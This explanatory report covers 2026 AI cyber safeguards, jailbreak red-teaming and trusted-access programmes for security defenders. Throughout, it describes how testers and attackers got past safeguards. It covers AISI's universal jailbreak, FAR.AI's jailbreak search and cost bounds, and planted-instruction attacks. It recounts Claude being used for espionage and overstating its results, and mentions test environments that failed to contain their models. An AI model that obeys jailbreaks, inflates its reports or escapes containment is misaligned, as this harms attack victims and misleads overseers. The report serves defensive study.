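Biology has similar cases, but a filter there can rely more on the subject of a question. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Most people with a biology question need neither field, though virologists and toxicologists lose legitimate help. In cybersecurity, the risky subjects are a whole profession's daily work. Fable's classifiers block exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems.

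Cyber work also overlaps with ordinary programming. Anthropic did not report a score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, a programming test, because reconstructing a finished program set off the model's cyber classifiers. People reconstruct programs to find flaws, but also to repair old software whose source code has been lost. OpenAI similarly warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

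Agents make the judgement even harder because the filter has to assess their actions as well as the user's request. An agent asked to find out why a server is slow might search for open connections, read configuration files and test passwords, which intruders also do. The filter has to assess each action quickly, since an agent can take hundreds in an hour, and without information about who owns the server.

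### False alarms

Malicious requests are probably rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.9%, would be correct.

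A developer could improve on this in at least two ways. It could run a second check on every flag, as OpenAI does, or it could use the original classifier only on high-risk accounts, where perhaps one request in 100 is malicious. The table shows the results for a million requests in each case, assuming the second check confirms 95% of the correct flags and clears 98% of the mistaken ones.

| | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
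|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts, one check | 95 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All accounts, two checks | 90 of 100 | 200 | 31% |
| High-risk accounts only, one check | 9,500 of 10,000 | 9,900 | 49% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets five more malicious requests through. Concentrating on high-risk accounts makes the flags far more reliable without changing the classifier, which is the main argument for setting stricter limits on some users than on others. This approach does not help against an attacker whose account looks normal.

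These numbers are invented, but they help interpret the real ones. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average. It is very unlikely that close to 5% of sessions were attacks, so most of the people affected were probably doing nothing wrong.

Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says it is equally robust. Both claims can be true if the blocks it removed were mistaken. In the first row of the table, for example, removing 60% of the flags, all from the mistaken ones, would leave about 4,040 flags, including all 95 correct ones. But a classifier that had become worse at recognising attacks would also block fewer requests, so the fall in blocks is not evidence of robustness. Measuring robustness requires tests with adversarial requests.

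Better classifiers can correct unwanted blocks only when the cause is misclassification. For example, more training may stop a classifier from labelling repairs to old software as attacks. But when a classifier correctly identifies an authorised tester's request for an exploit, a rule blocks the request. The tester needs either a different rule or a way to prove who they are.

### Blocked defenders and the developers' replies

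Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders met high refusal rates across the frontier models. After the release of Fable 5, some users complained that its safeguards interfered with even the most innocuous security tasks. *Claude Fable 5*, by CovertSwarm, a company that tests its clients' defences by attacking them, points out that the figure of 5% of sessions affected by the safeguards is an average over all users. It argues that an office worker would hardly notice the blocks, but that they fall on the work security workers are employed to do.

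O'Reilly's test illustrates both the complaint and the strength of the safeguard, because Fable 5 did none of the work even though it was authorised.

Other critics thought the safeguards too weak. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, said that even lazy adversaries had repeatedly got past the safeguards on language models. If he is right, the filters mostly hinder honest people. O'Reilly's result and the larger share of jailbreaks that Astra refuses are some evidence against his claim, but neither shows how the safeguards would hold up against a well-funded group that worked for months to get past them.

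Anthropic apologised for initially giving Fable 5 invisible safeguards against some work on developing language models, so that users didn't know when the safeguards were operating. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company called this "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic changed the safeguard to hand such requests to an Opus model. It warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms for a time. In the same statement, it promised to make the cyber and biology classifiers trigger less often on harmless requests, and told users how to report mistaken flags.

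OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long term, and said it would keep adjusting them. Both companies also direct security professionals to programmes that give vetted users less restricted models. Vetting addresses the lack of proof of authorisation more directly than a better classifier could. But it excludes people with a legitimate need and no employer or credentials to prove it, such as the reader who came across the flaw in the library program.

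### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

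The model's trained refusals failed because the operators hid the purpose of the work from it. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days establishing its extent. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later said it had expanded its detection and built better classifiers.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. It also reported that Claude overstated its results. The model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

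Several security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that would have let others look for the same intruders or confirm who they were. The group relied mostly on common open-source tools, which suggested to some critics that the model had sped up familiar methods rather than made new ones possible. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could.

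The 80% to 90% figure is the weakest part of the report because its meaning depends on what Anthropic counted. An agent that runs 5,000 routine commands while a person makes five decisions has done 99.9% of the actions, but the five decisions may have determined whether the attack succeeded. Results on cyber ranges are consistent with a modest reading of the figure. No model completed AISI's 32-step company network until April 2026, seven months after the campaign, so it is unsurprising that GTG-1002 still needed people at the important points and failed against most of its targets.

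The doubts are more about how much of the work was automated than about whether Anthropic found and banned the accounts. Banning them could stop further intrusions but could not undo those that had succeeded. Speed will matter more with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in a median of 15.4 hours, so an attack at that pace could be over long before a ten-day investigation ended.

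## Adversarial testing of the safeguards

GTG-1002's operators got past Claude's trained refusals in a real espionage campaign, which is how Anthropic learned of the weakness. Developers use red teaming, in which people or programs play the adversary, to try to find such weaknesses before attackers do. A red team tries to get forbidden help from a model with its safeguards on, whereas many capability evaluators test without them.

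OpenAI thinks every deep learning model probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. The most useful result of a test is therefore the amount of time or money needed to find one.

Results about safeguards go out of date faster than results about capability because a developer can change a filter in a day. A red team's report may therefore describe a system that customers no longer use.

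### How a testing campaign works

A testing campaign starts with a decision about what is forbidden. When Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the public in July 2026, it published a detailed list of the harms the model's cyber classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. Without such a list, outside testers who get help with an exploit cannot tell whether they have beaten the safeguards or received an answer the policy allows.

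For Astra, OpenAI based its testing on three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It prioritizes jailbreaks that attackers could reuse widely, but also tracks narrow ones that would enable an important step in a severe attack.

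OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the company's private safeguard policies, so they could often see why an attempt had failed. Automated attackers searched on a much larger scale. One measured part of this work took about 200,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $300,000 at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. That estimate covers only running Astra, not the models that attacked it. It can't be used to calculate the cost of finding a jailbreak, because OpenAI did not publish how many the search found or how soon it found the first.

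The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added protections against them and kept testing those protections. It also ran regression tests, which repeat attacks that once succeeded, because a fix can stop working when the developer retrains the model. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench.

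Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra before its release. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's two-part criteria. A jailbreak must get answers that the policy forbids, and OpenAI then measures how much of the model's ability survives, first on a few ExploitBench tasks and then on the whole benchmark. If a model solves 40 tasks with its safeguards off but only 4 under a jailbreak, for example, the attacker gets a much weaker tool.

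The outside testers found no jailbreaks that met the criteria, but they may have found some that didn't. OpenAI's own testers, who could see more, found jailbreaks. Their better access may explain the difference, or OpenAI may have fixed those weaknesses before the outside testers looked for them.

Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, tested attacks in which a third party plants instructions in material that an agent reads. It used 1,810 curated attacks on coding, computer use and other tasks that involve tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

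### AISI's test of GPT-5.5

Government institutes also take part in these campaigns. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in spring 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak took six hours to develop.

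OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The public record of this test therefore includes an independent finding that the safeguards failed, but only OpenAI's own claim that they were fixed.

Six hours of expert work costs $1,200 at an assumed wage of $200 an hour. Most criminals lack AISI's experience and would need longer. They would also have to use ordinary accounts, which OpenAI can restrict or ban when it notices repeated attempts. But a universal jailbreak only has to be found once, and whoever finds it can share it with people who have no skill.

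OpenAI says it used findings from its automated red teaming to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards against universal jailbreaks. A test in July provides independent evidence about that model and Anthropic's Fable 5.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares the safeguards of four leading models on behalf of FAR.AI, a non-profit organisation that tests models for many developers before release. The comparison covers cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive.

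Timm and colleagues began with 67 known techniques, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer composed the other 500. They first tested each candidate on 8 harmful requests in each field. Candidates that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that passed that round went on to the full set of 72. They called a candidate universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in one field.

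AI graders decided whether each answer gave real, specific help. People checked 600 of the verdicts. In the cyber cases, the graders never marked a failed jailbreak as successful, but they missed 5 of 44 successes.

Timm and colleagues estimate the price of finding a universal candidate by imagining an attacker who tries random candidates one at a time. The attacker tests each on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about a hundred, stopping at the first that proves universal. The expected cost is roughly the price of one attempt, times the average number of attempts per candidate, times the number of candidates tried. If an attempt costs 5 cents, a candidate takes 20 attempts on average, and one candidate in 200 works, the expected cost is $200. The full method raises the price when the successful candidates are very similar, because variations on one trick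 reveal only one weakness.

The table gives the results for cyber, along with the cost for a less careful attacker who skips the quick first test.

| Model | Cost with a quick first test | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $206 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $581 | about $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |

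These prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They are also based on a random search. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random candidates (about 6%) were universal in at least one field, compared with 385 of the expert red-teamer's 500 (77%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. An attacker with the red-teamer's experience would probably pay far less than the prices in the table.

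Timm and colleagues also sent the same harmful requests without any jailbreak. Fable 5's service blocked every cyber request before the model began to answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked 81% of the technical ones and 94% of the more general ones. The services for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none at that stage, so they depended on the model's own refusal or on later checks. Four models are too few to prove that the early filters made the difference, but the pattern is consistent with the argument for several layers of safeguards. Every request in the test was harmful, so the results, like Astra's refusal rate, don't measure how often harmless requests are blocked.

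### The price when nobody finds a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could not calculate an average cost. They calculated a lower bound instead. Suppose that testers try 1,000 random candidates at $30 each and none works. The true share of working candidates, *p*, might still be above zero. The largest value that is reasonably consistent with the result is the one that would produce 1,000 failures in a row only 5% of the time:

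(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is about 3 in 1,000. (For any large number of candidates *n*, it is −ln 0.05 divided by *n*, or about 3/*n*.) If at most 3 in 1,000 candidates work, an attacker has to try at least 333 on average, which costs $10,000. The leaderboard would show this as "more than $10,000".

The testers in this example spent $30,000, and the bound is a third of that. If they had stopped after 100 candidates, they would have spent $3,000 and reported "more than $1,000" for the same model. The bound therefore depends on how much the testers spent, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may not have equally strong safeguards, even though they have the same figure in the table.

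Timm and colleagues write that, if a jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least" the stated amount. This claim is too strong because the amount is an average, and an attacker could spend less. If 3 in 1,000 candidate jailbreaks work, an attacker has a 26% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰) of finding one among the first hundred, while spending no more than $3,000.

The bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which they describe as powerful but often more expensive. GPT-5.5 shows how much this can matter. It also withstood all 1,500 of their candidates, although AISI's experts had earlier broken its safeguards in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards between the two tests, which may explain the better result. AISI's jailbreak may also have been of a kind that FAR.AI's method would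 have missed.

### The minimal standard

FAR.AI uses the same set of jailbreaks to define a minimal standard, which a model meets if no known or easily found version of them can reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. To meet it, Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers independently, and testing jailbreaks in combination as well as singly. Other developers already use such defences and have described them publicly.

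Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it, because a model that meets it may still be insecure, while one that fails lacks protection that its developer could have copied from a competitor. The standard measures whether the model complies, but not whether the instructions it gives are correct. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that this effect is smaller in more capable models, so developers cannot rely on it for extra protection.

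### The access that outside testers need

A tester who sees only a refusal has to guess whether the model or a filter was responsible. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of access. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes all the internals and the ability to retrain the model.

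They combine these levels of access with the amount of information and time testers are given. They think black-box access and minimal information may be enough for a minor update, but recommend grey-box access and substantial information when a model is much more capable than the last. White-box access would suit cases where the release decision depends on the result. Their proposals concern capability tests, but the reasoning also applies to safeguards, because a tester who can see more is less likely to miss a weakness.

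The companies do not use these terms consistently. OpenAI said its four private testers had grey-box access to Astra because they learned which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. That information helps a red team a great deal, but it is not the access to the model's internals that Charnock and colleagues mean by the term.

Evaluators often have little time. AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators testing safeguards need time to find a weakness and more time to try to break the fix, as AISI's unfinished check of GPT-5.5 showed.

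More access also creates more danger. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven risks for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from its answers
- tampering with the model
- bypass of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login credentials
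- access that continues after the work has ended

A red team's records are a hazard because they contain attacks that work. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers' findings about a classifier's weaknesses could help real attackers if they leaked. FAR.AI removed such details from its public report and offers the full version only to governments, developers and established researchers.

Hurel and colleagues rate each risk against six types of access, from sending requests to using the developer's computers. They match the risks with precautions, such as giving testers only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date, and state whether the developer, the evaluator or both are responsible. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google supported the project. Their framework covers private evaluators and closed models, so it does not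 specify what a government institute should see.

The evaluator's own computers are another risk, because some test environments have failed to contain the models running in them. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that run its riskier tests.

### Severity ratings

A developer that receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first. Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of flaws. Anthropic modelled a draft scale for jailbreaks on it, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme for defenders, worked on the draft.

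Anthropic proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks after a reported bypass of Fable 5 led to the US order of June 2026. It argued that the episode showed the industry had no consistent way to judge them. According to Quartz (2026), the scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily an attacker could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it.

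The draft compares what a jailbreak provides with what attackers can already do. Its example, described by IT Brief New Zealand, is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Before the flaw became public in 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been a major gain for an attacker. Today it would add nothing, because ordinary scanners find the flaw.

This is sensible, but a rating can then fall even if the safeguards haven't improved. If several companies release models that write exploits freely, a jailbreak that gets exploits from one more model will look less severe. Amazon's threshold for dangerous capability has the same weakness.

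In September 2026 OpenAI said it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system. It did not name the partners or publish a scale, so it is unclear whether the companies will agree on one. A shared scale would be most useful if it came with deadlines, such as one week to fix a jailbreak with the highest rating.

### Reporting and rapid repair

OpenAI has a rapid-response programme that investigates new jailbreaks around the clock. Anthropic announced a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a service researchers use to report security flaws.

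Reporting a jailbreak does not oblige a company to fix it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, and his co-authors complain that companies listen to him but dispute the severity of his findings, decide the timetable for fixes on their own and do not promise to act. According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation would benefit from stronger disclosure rules, but he also has better contacts than most researchers, so an unknown researcher can probably expect a worse response.

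### Whether a higher cost deters attackers

The main objection to adversarial testing is that a pass shows only that those particular testers failed to break the safeguards. GPT-5.5's two results support this objection, because FAR.AI's testing made the safeguards look stronger than AISI's did. More testing reduces the uncertainty but cannot remove it, because nobody can list every attack in advance.

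Developers can reply that imperfect safeguards are enough if they make an attack too expensive. Suppose a jailbreak costs a gang $15,000 to find and brings in $1,000 a day while it works. If the developer repairs the weakness after 5 days, the gang loses $10,000. If the repair takes 60 days, the gang makes $45,000. Fast repair can therefore deter an attacker even when the safeguards will eventually fail.

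The reply depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak. A company can repair a weakness within hours of a researcher reporting it, but an attacker will not report it, and a careful attacker may use it too rarely to attract attention. The reply also depends on the attacker being sensitive to cost. A state intelligence service could easily afford $15,000, and a single successful intrusion could justify the expense.

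An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can also look for another model that will help, as Timm and colleagues warn. But a jailbreak is only as useful as the model it unlocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheap to break, but it was far weaker than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. It may still be good enough for phishing or simple ransomware. For attacks on hardened targets, the safeguards of the few most capable models matter much more. Making those safeguards expensive to break denies most criminals a capability they cannot easily get elsewhere.

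## Restricted access for defenders

Safeguards that hinder criminals also hinder the professionals who find and fix security flaws. Developers address this mainly through trusted access, which gives vetted users a less restricted model than the public gets. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes. Google has begun offering vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber safeguards, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

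### The reasoning behind staged release

Trusted access can be a permanent arrangement for professionals or the first step of a staged release. In a staged release, a developer first gives a new model to defenders, who use it to find and patch flaws. The developer widens access once the most important software is safer, so that attackers who later get an equally capable model find less to exploit.

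Restricted access works only if defenders patch their software before rivals catch up. Suppose the firm that sells the library program gets early access in April, finds 60 serious flaws and can fix 10 a month. It will have fixed all 60 if attackers get a comparable model in October, but only 30 if they get one in July. A library that takes a month to install each patch would still be exposed to 40 flaws in July.

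Defenders keep their lead when a rival develops a similar model, as long as that model's safeguards keep attackers from using it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and expressed concern that they could release them without such safeguards.

Access must also not leak, because a leak gives attackers the same head start. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance a year of losing control of an account. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and with 200 it is 87%. Admitting more defenders therefore gets more software patched in time but makes a leak more likely.

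### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations, about 50 at first, so that they could search important software for flaws. ASIS International's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple and Broadcom among them.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic for others. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

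In late May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. Anthropic repeated this on 2 June. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users.

The first stage had lasted nine weeks. By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it so the software's owner can fix it. A company that learned of a flaw on Glasswing's first day would still have been within that period when Fable 5 came out. But Fable 5 redirects cyber requests to a weaker model, so the public got the new model's general abilities without most of its hacking skill. Anthropic has widened access to that skill more slowly, and only for users it approves.

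The programme was also interrupted on 12 June, when a US order on foreign users led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone, including defenders. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, and the remaining restrictions ended on 30 June.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Organisations can now apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. They don't need to join the verification programme, Pogorelec reports. Confining the model to one task limits what a dishonest customer can do with it, although a customer who had obtained a target's code could still try to scan it.

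### From Trusted Access for Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI was planning restricted access before Mythos Preview appeared. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reported that the company's models had improved from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag tasks in three months. The company promised vetted customers tiered access to stronger capabilities for defensive work, TechInformed reported.

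A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* noted that OpenAI presented the release as broader access for verified defenders, whereas Anthropic had given access to a small group of mostly large companies.

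In May OpenAI brought its security work together under the name Daybreak. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* describes three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with "Trusted Access for Cyber" for verified defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on a client's systems. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in June. By then OpenAI was putting more emphasis on repair, and its *Daybreak* (2026) announced tools for finding flaws and automating patches.

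In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for work such as reviewing code, studying malware and responding to intrusions. Daybreak Red is for specialists who write exploits or test a client's defences by attacking them. It came with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the second model it rated Critical, on 5 November. It staged the release among its Red customers, whom it had already vetted. A small group got the model first, and OpenAI planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. The same day, it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*.

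### What vetting unlocks

The table shows the main routes to a less restricted model at the two companies in November 2026.

| Route | Who can use it | What it unlocks | What stays limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos 5.2 for scanning code and tracking repairs | Use of Mythos outside the product |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organisations that Anthropic approves | Mythos 5.2 for work such as penetration testing | Anthropic lifts only certain safeguards |
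| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved people and organisations | General models without the outer cyber filters | The model's own trained refusals |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Those who get a separate approval | Models trained for cyber work, with fewer refusals | Work outside the authorised scope |

Blue and Red differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI measured how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or gaining administrator privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards in place and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Removing the outer filters made almost no difference for these requests because the model's training still led it to refuse. Blue may help much more with ordinary defensive work, which this test did not cover.

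GPT-5.6-Cyber refused less often than Sol but was not always more skilled. It did better on one benchmark at turning known flaws into exploits. Sol with Blue access did best on another under the standard limits, and also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. Red customers in August therefore benefited as much from fewer refusals as from greater skill. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

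Restricted access can be very useful to a specialist. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, which built Zero Energy with AISI, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete a task that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of occasional attempts. OpenAI selected this favourable comment for its own announcement.

### How the companies vet users

OpenAI checks applicants' identities, restricts what they may use the models for, and makes them attest that their work is authorised. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for developers, adds that Red needs separate approval and set-up. Since 1 September, all individual Daybreak accounts have required a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. OpenAI introduced further identity checks with GPT-6 Cyber, and the model must check in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

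These measures address different dangers. An identity check deters criminals who want to stay anonymous, and a hardware key makes a stolen password much less useful. An attestation does little to stop someone willing to lie, but it makes it easier for OpenAI to act against them afterwards. None of these measures does much to stop a real security tester who also attacks systems without permission, so OpenAI has to detect such attacks from how the tester uses the model.

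Monitoring is harder under restricted access than on the public service, because approved users are supposed to write exploits. If a tester with permission to attack one bank used the model on another, the commands might be identical, and the target's address would be the only sign of misuse. A list of authorised systems would make such misuse easier to spot. OpenAI recommends that customers define one, mainly to keep the model itself to those systems.

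OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Neither company has published how many applicants it rejects or how often it later finds that an approved user was an attacker. Without the second figure, outsiders cannot tell how much protection the vetting provides.

### The reported leak of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg News reported on 21 April that several unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service.

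If the report is right, access leaked within hours, even though the programme included only about 50 organisations. Those who gained access seem to have been a handful of enthusiasts. A state intelligence service has more skill and more reason to try, and journalists would be less likely to hear about its success.

The leak was still much less damaging than theft of the model's parameters would have been. People who use a model through its developer's servers lose access when the developer cuts them off, and their requests leave records. A thief with a copy of the model could run it indefinitely, unmonitored. Staged release can still work after a short leak of access if the developer notices it quickly. Two weeks passed between the reported break-in and the news of it, long enough to search a great deal of code for vulnerabilities.

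### What defenders found

By 22 May, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

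The 10,000 figure is a count of discoveries, and Anthropic did not say how many the partners had repaired. It withheld details because publishing them would have helped attackers. There was some indirect evidence of repair. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release, and Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing.

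Mozilla provides the clearest case of a defender both finding and fixing flaws. With Mythos Preview, it found and patched 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions share much of their code, so most of the extra flaws were probably already present in version 148.

In November OpenAI reported that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high severity and began issuing fixes. The researchers also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Someone with an ordinary account on a machine could use these exploits to take full control of it, which is how an intruder gains privileges. In July a study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many exploits.

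The bug hunt cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. If that figure covers only the Linux work, each exploit cost about $1,270.

Accounts of the repairs conflict. The Vanguard USA cites a report that the owners had patched all of these flaws. UA.News, relaying another outlet, says that Mozilla had only begun issuing fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. The second account is more specific and more plausible, since 304 is only about a third of 948 and the developers may not have adopted the proposed repairs.

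Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work on Firefox with Claude during the year had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", as expected if a program has a limited number of flaws and defenders are fixing them. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1 in comparable searches. A better model can apparently still find flaws that its predecessor missed, so defenders need a new head start each time a substantially better model appears.

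### The repair bottleneck

Finding a software flaw is now often the quickest part of fixing it. Before the maintainers can start on a patch, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Many of their maintainers are volunteers. The table shows the status of the serious flaws as of 22 May.

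| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

People had checked 28% of the 6,202 serious findings, and maintainers had patched 1.2%. Maintainers knew about 530 of the findings and had patched 14% of those. Anthropic had reported some flaws without checking them first, when maintainers asked it to.

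Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were recent and still within the 90-day period, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the system for handling reports was already overloaded. Maintainers were receiving many poor reports written by other AI tools, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

In September the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that about 10% of the flaws Mythos had discovered had been disclosed and less than 1% had been fixed. In May, 8.5% of the serious open-source flaws had been disclosed and 1.2% had been fixed. If his estimate covers a similar set of findings, checking and repair barely kept up with discovery over the summer. The 90-day period also explains less of the low figures in September than it did in May, because it had run out for anything reported by early June.

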